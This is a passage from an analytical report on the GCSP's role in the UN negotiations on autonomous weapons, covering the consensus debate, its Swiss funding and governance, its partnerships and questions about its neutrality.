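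The major powers' participation was also uncertain. The United States voted against the resolution that set up the June exchanges and did not attend them. Russia also voted against it, but attended and said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus. China voted in favour and supported a new process. Vestner and Cleobury suggested that requiring consensus for any outcome might make Washington and Moscow more willing to take part. Their suggestion is consistent with the GCSP's case for the GGE, but it would also let either government block the recommendations. The risk is smaller than in a treaty negotiation, since a working group can be useful for discussion even if it never agrees on a final text.

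### The case for negotiating elsewhere

Campaigners think the consensus rule is the main reason there is no treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that an overwhelming majority at the Review Conference wanted a mandate leading to binding rules. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). They did not get one, and Løvold, whose newsletter is published by the advocacy group Lex International, concludes that consensus turned broad support for new law into a non-binding minimum. On this view, supporters of a treaty would do better in a forum where they can outvote its opponents.

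The Guardian also reported that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is fair only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. Even some governments in the process have lost patience. Before the GGE's last session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

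Both sides have some historical support. The ICRC (2026) points out that the CCW banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread, so the convention has produced a preventive ban at least once. It also mentions the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Supporters answer that such treaties bind the many states that do join and make the weapons harder for everyone else to justify. But the states most likely to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons are among the leading developers.

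The November outcome supports the campaigners on one point, since working with the United States and Russia in the GGE did not persuade either to accept a prohibition. But it gives no reason to think that they would obey a treaty made without them, and both had voted against even the mild October resolution. The disagreement with the GCSP therefore depends largely on how much a treaty is worth without the main military powers. Cleobury wrote that such a treaty would be less effective, which does not rule out that it would be worth having.

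Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, objects to treating the choice as a treaty or nothing. He reports in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers want wholesale change and fear that a modest result would prevent a better one later. Others value political declarations and guidance on existing law as steps towards new norms. The GCSP combines elements of both positions. It wants a binding prohibition but also supports codes of conduct and regular meetings among states that have signed declarations.

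### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of armed conflict applies to every weapon and already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. They argue that a new treaty would either repeat those duties or forbid weapons that armed forces could use lawfully. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Løvold reports that one draft during the Review Conference described an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

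Some states also have self-interested reasons to resist limits. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, the Associated Press reported. Vestner and Cleobury observe that states with advanced military AI have seen it succeed on the battlefield and do not want to limit their own use of it.

The GCSP accepts that existing law applies but objects that it does not specify how much a person must understand before approving a machine's choice. Two governments can therefore claim to comply while one gives its operators an hour and the other eight seconds. National manuals, which opponents of a treaty could propose instead, would help fill this gap, but a government can change its own manual whenever it likes, and its adversaries may never see it.

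### The forecast of 2024

The GCSP ended its submission by predicting that, if the GGE failed to reach consensus on a legally binding instrument, "a large majority of states" would probably favour opening negotiations in the General Assembly. This prediction can now be partly tested against events.

The GGE agreed on elements of an instrument in September 2026 but not on whether it should be binding, so the condition was largely met. The predicted response has not followed. In October, a large majority in the First Committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to negotiate. This shows that a majority wants negotiations and, at that point, still preferred to hold them in the existing forum.

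In 2025, before the GGE's mandate ended, talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The New York discussions took place outside the GGE but were not treaty negotiations, so they did not test the GCSP's warning about a parallel process. The GGE still adopted its report.

The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and the GCSP judged the GGE the most realistic route to one. That judgement has held up only relative to the alternatives, since the GGE missed the deadline but no other forum came closer.

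The First Committee's first chance to respond to the Review Conference will come when it next meets, in autumn 2027. Governments that oppose a move to the General Assembly will then be able to use the GCSP's own reasoning, because the CCW has until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and a rival process would again begin before the CCW had finished. The GCSP did not say how long states should wait before they treat the CCW as having failed, so any party that prefers delay can agree to another extension.

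## Ties to the Swiss government, UNIDIR and the Geneva Internet Platform

The GCSP depends on the support of the Swiss government, which itself takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI. Several other organisations in Geneva follow the same talks, and it is easy to assume they are GCSP partners when they are not. Some bodies fund or govern the GCSP, some run projects with it, and others only work on the same subject.

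| Body | Funds or governs the GCSP | Documented joint work | Work on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss foreign ministry | Holds two seats on the governing council | Workshop on AI in counter-terrorism | Represents Switzerland in the GGE |
| Swiss defence ministry and armed forces | Ministry holds one seat | Defence innovation project, officer training | Possible user of military AI |
| UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate | No | Workshop on AI in counter-terrorism | AI in counter-terrorism, not the weapons talks |
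| Stanford University | No | Defence innovation project | Defence innovation |
| UNIDIR | No | None found | Workshops for GGE delegates, AI conference |
| Geneva Internet Platform | No | None found, apart from a podcast interview by the body that runs it | Reports on the GGE |

### Swiss origins and Swiss money

The GCSP traces its origins to the summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev near Geneva in November 1985. The meeting persuaded the Swiss government that it needed more expertise in disarmament and international security, so it set up a nine-month course for Swiss and foreign officials. In 1995 Adolf Ogi, a member of the Swiss cabinet, launched an international foundation to extend the course's reach. Eleven states agreed to send a representative to the foundation's governing body, the Foundation Council, according to the GCSP's annual report for 2023. In 1996 Switzerland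 joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members, and made the GCSP its practical contribution.

In 2025 the GCSP had an income of CHF 16.3 million, nearly all of it from contributions, and spent CHF 16.1 million. It says about 25% of its annual funding comes from third parties. The rest, roughly CHF 12 million, presumably comes from the Swiss state, but the accounts do not break down contributions by source.

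The third parties include some of the Council's own members. Austria, Canada, China, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have made voluntary contributions in recent years. The GCSP also lists the UN, the European Union, the Saudi foreign ministry and several private foundations. It does not say how much each gave. Together they provide about a quarter of the budget, so the GCSP could probably survive losing any one of them more easily than a large cut in Swiss support.

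### Who sits on the Council

Most member states have one representative on the Council, but at the end of 2025 Switzerland had three serving officials on it: the head of the foreign ministry's Human Security Division, a deputy director from the defence ministry, and the ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva. Switzerland also had an honorary member, and the Canton of Geneva had two representatives.

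The Council has a five-member bureau. Two members are Swiss officials and one represents the canton. The other two are the current French disarmament ambassador and Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, who presides over the Council. The full Council approves the accounts and the general strategy, while the executive director and senior staff run the GCSP from day to day. This division of work helps explain how the GCSP could call for a binding prohibition on some autonomous weapons while the United States, which opposes one, had a seat on the Council.

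Julien Thöni, one of the two Swiss officials on the bureau, went on to preside over the CCW Review Conference in November 2026. This is the closest personal link between the GCSP's leadership and the talks on autonomous weapons. However, the seat seems to come with his job as disarmament ambassador, since his predecessor, Felix Baumann, also sat on the bureau. Thöni's seat gave the GCSP an easy way to reach the conference president, but there is no evidence that the GCSP advised him or that he acted on its views.

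Thöni sat on the Council with other disarmament diplomats. France, India, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were also represented there by their ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, and the United States by its deputy. Diplomats in these posts often deal with the CCW as well.

The Council is less useful for reaching the governments that have pushed hardest for a treaty. Of the seven states that proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, only Austria, Belgium and Ireland are members. The Council has no Latin American members, so Brazil, a leading supporter of the rolling text, is absent. Senegal is the only member from sub-Saharan Africa.

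### Projects with Swiss ministries and the armed forces

In 2025 the GCSP held a workshop on AI and counter-terrorism with the Swiss foreign ministry and the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which supports the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism committee. Experts discussed the legal, ethical and operational problems of using AI against terrorism, and its possible benefits. The workshop is part of a wider project on approaches centred on human rights, according to the GCSP's *Building Peace Through Policy*.

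The workshop's subject overlaps with the GGE's on human control. If software marks a traveller as a suspect and an officer has a few seconds to confirm it, the officer's review may be only nominal, which is also the GCSP's concern about human control of weapons. But much counter-terrorism is police and intelligence work, to which human rights law applies, whereas the GGE discusses weapons and the law of armed conflict. The UN partner was also a Security Council body with no part in the CCW. The workshop is therefore evidence that the GCSP works with the UN on AI, but not that it does so on autonomous weapons.

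The International Defence Innovation Project has a more military purpose. The GCSP runs it with the Swiss Armed Forces and Stanford University to study what drives defence innovation, what effects it has and how to govern it. By the end of 2025, the project had built a network of more than 80 academic, policy, legal and technical experts and held a workshop, a symposium and a discussion with the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces on how armies can adapt quickly. As part of the project, the GCSP also provided the armed forces with tailored advice and desk research.

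The GCSP had worked for the Swiss military on new technology before. In 2022 it studied trends in military robotics, according to its annual report for that year. The study compared Switzerland's institutions and research capacity with those of several other European countries and considered what the findings meant for the Swiss Armed Forces' development and deployment of robotic systems. This topic is much closer to the GGE's subject than counter-terrorism is, although not all military robots are autonomous weapons.

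In June 2023 the GCSP organised a symposium on modern warfare for 85 Swiss general staff officers, its first event of that size for the armed forces. Jean-Marc Rickli, who led the role-play on autonomous weapons in May 2023, joined the army chief's advisory board on digitalisation that year. The GCSP still had an advisory role there in 2025. The centre also trains future Swiss lieutenant colonels and colonels, and holds seminars for experts from the Swiss security services.

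The GCSP has therefore helped the Swiss army understand new military technology while asking states to restrict some of it. The two activities are compatible, because an army that wants to use robots lawfully has to know where the limits should be. The GCSP may also learn from officers which limits would work in practice. But a client deciding what to buy has an interest in avoiding restrictions on its choices, and the GCSP does not explain how it separates its advice to the army from its public positions.

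The GCSP's longest documented project on military AI, the Geneva Process on AI Principles, had an American partner. The GCSP launched it in 2022 to examine the principles that states and armed forces were adopting for military AI. A workshop on 13–14 June 2022 covered their legal implications, and another on 29–30 November covered the technical difficulties of applying them. The GCSP then published a series of articles with Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The work continued in 2023, and the GCSP wrote about legal reviews of AI weapons with the same institute in 2025.

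### Switzerland's own part in the talks

Switzerland is a party to the CCW with its own delegation, and the GCSP's statements do not commit it. Switzerland has served as a Friend of the Chair in the GGE, a role in which a diplomat helps the chair seek agreement on part of the text. It will also host the 2027 summit in the AI series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. That series has dealt mainly with civilian AI, unlike the REAIM summits on military uses.

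The GCSP's annual report for 2025 does not describe any role for the GCSP in either of these. The omission means little for the 2027 summit, because preparations may have begun after the period the report covers. It is more significant for the GGE, since the GCSP usually publicises its help to Swiss diplomacy. Its annual report for 2022 says it was drafting policy briefs "to advance Swiss priorities" at the UN Security Council, which Switzerland joined in January 2023. In July 2022 it organised a NATO symposium in Geneva for the Swiss foreign ministry, with more than 250 representatives from 54 countries. In 2025 it held a conference that produced ideas for Switzerland's 2026 chairmanship of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

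The GCSP is in regular contact with the Swiss delegation to the GGE and may have advised it privately, but none of the documented projects shows that it did. Switzerland co-organised side events on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2023 with organisations other than the GCSP.

### UNIDIR

Of the bodies in the table, UNIDIR overlaps most with the GCSP in its work on autonomous weapons and military AI, but it is more closely connected with the official talks.

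The four scenario workshops that it ran during the GGE's last session are a good example. A scenario might describe a weapon that can search an area for an hour and what the commander knows about civilians there. Delegates then consider whether the law of armed conflict allows the commander to launch it. If they disagree, they have to explain whether they read the law differently or make different assumptions about the technology. A government that opposes a treaty can take part without conceding anything, because the exercise concerns existing law. The workshops took place in the mornings before the official meetings, so delegates could use what they had learned the same day.

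UNIDIR also holds an annual conference on AI, security and ethics, which presents military AI to a wider audience than the GGE does. In June 2026, the month of the informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, UNIDIR launched a centre of excellence. The centre gives governments another source of advice and training in Geneva, alongside the GCSP.

The GCSP's 2025 report does not mention UNIDIR, although it names many other partners, from the World Health Organization to the Atlantic Council. It lists the UN among the GCSP's donors, but does not specify which parts of the UN gave money. The UN's side-event lists for 2025 and 2026 show no joint GCSP-UNIDIR events. Staff of the two organisations may well speak at each other's meetings, as specialists in a small field often do, but the available evidence suggests that the organisations work separately.

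UNIDIR worked with delegates during the session, while the GCSP's courses may help future delegates but are less directly related to the text under discussion. A foreign ministry could use both to prepare a new diplomat, starting with a GCSP course on disarmament law and moving on to UNIDIR's scenarios during the session.

### The Geneva Internet Platform

The Swiss authorities set up the Geneva Internet Platform to help governments and others follow digital policy. DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, runs it. The platform's observatory, Digital Watch, follows the GGE and has reported on some of its side events. Its coverage helps small missions that cannot send someone to every meeting, and gives outsiders a record of discussions that official reports usually leave out.

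The only documented contact with the GCSP is DiploFoundation's June 2023 podcast interview with the GCSP's executive director, Thomas Greminger. The GCSP's listing does not indicate that the interview covered autonomous weapons. The GCSP's account of its digital work in 2025 mentions the AI for Good platform, the technical university ETH Zurich and the US mission in Geneva, but not the Geneva Internet Platform.

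The Geneva Internet Platform and the GCSP both have Swiss backing but do different jobs. The platform mainly reports on negotiations, while the GCSP teaches, advises and argues for particular results. There is no sign that they coordinate their work on the GGE.

### Why Russia is not on the Council

Russia and Ukraine were both founding members of the GCSP. The GCSP's *Annexes* to an earlier annual report still list Russia among the 53 member states at the end of 2021, represented by its ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Russia does not appear on the list for the end of 2025.

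The GCSP (2022) said in a statement on 12 May 2022 that the Council had revoked Russia's membership "until further notice". The Council had voted on the proposal, which came from Ukraine, two days earlier, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of the country. The GCSP's statutes required two thirds of the members to be present and three quarters of those present to vote in favour. Of the 37 members present, 31 voted in favour, three more than needed, while two voted against, two abstained and two did not vote.

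The later membership numbers are consistent with this. In November 2022 the GCSP's *Thailand becomes the 53rd member to join the Geneva Centre for Security* (2022) counted Thailand as the 53rd member, although the Council had already reached 53 with Russia a year before. Iraq and Kuwait then brought the total to 55. Belarus, which has supported Russia in the war, kept its seat.

Russia could have blocked the decision under the CCW's consensus rule, but a large majority of the Council could remove Russia without its consent.

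### How neutral the GCSP is

In its annual report for 2022, the GCSP called itself a neutral third party with "no stake in any particular outcome – except enhanced security". It was claiming to be neutral both between states and between outcomes.

The Council's membership gives some support to the claim about states. Its members include the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. The United States and China have also given money. But a seat requires little of a government and does not show that it trusts the GCSP with anything sensitive.

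Attendance at the GCSP's dialogues is better evidence, because it is voluntary. Russian experts and officials continued to meet Americans there in 2022 to discuss nuclear risks after the two governments had suspended their official talks. The GCSP reported at the end of 2023 that it had also held eight confidential sessions on Syria between American and Russian experts over two years. Russia's loss of its seat on the Council evidently did not stop its specialists from using the GCSP as a meeting place.

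Russia nevertheless has reasons to doubt that the GCSP is neutral towards it. One is the vote, and another is Levitte's message in the 2022 report, where he wrote that President Putin had been "attempting to destroy a country". Although many governments would agree, and a neutral host can say who started the war, Levitte wrote this as president of the GCSP's Council, in its official report. The GCSP's military contacts are also mostly Western. NATO recognises it as a training centre, it teaches German staff officers, and one of its experts gave a keynote address at a European Defence Agency conference on autonomous systems in 2025.

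The claim to have no stake in the outcome is hard to accept on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the GCSP told states they should agree on a binding prohibition, which the United States and Russia oppose. It may regard this as "enhanced security", but the two governments dispute that. An American or Russian official whom the GCSP invited to a private dialogue on the subject would know what the host wanted. The GCSP could point out that it preferred negotiations in the GGE, where both countries could block any text. This may make its advocacy easier for them to tolerate.

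Swiss funding raises a different concern, because Switzerland is neutral in wars but has its own interests in negotiations. A useful test of the GCSP's independence would be whether it has ever publicly disagreed with the Swiss government about autonomous weapons. Its annual reports describe no such disagreement, but they are written partly for donors and so are unlikely to mention one. The GCSP names many of its donors and says that partners commission some of its projects. A delegate can therefore see that governments and armed forces are among its clients, but usually cannot tell which of them paid for a particular piece of work. The GCSP could make its position easier to judge by publishing how much each donor gives and who pays for each project on military AI.
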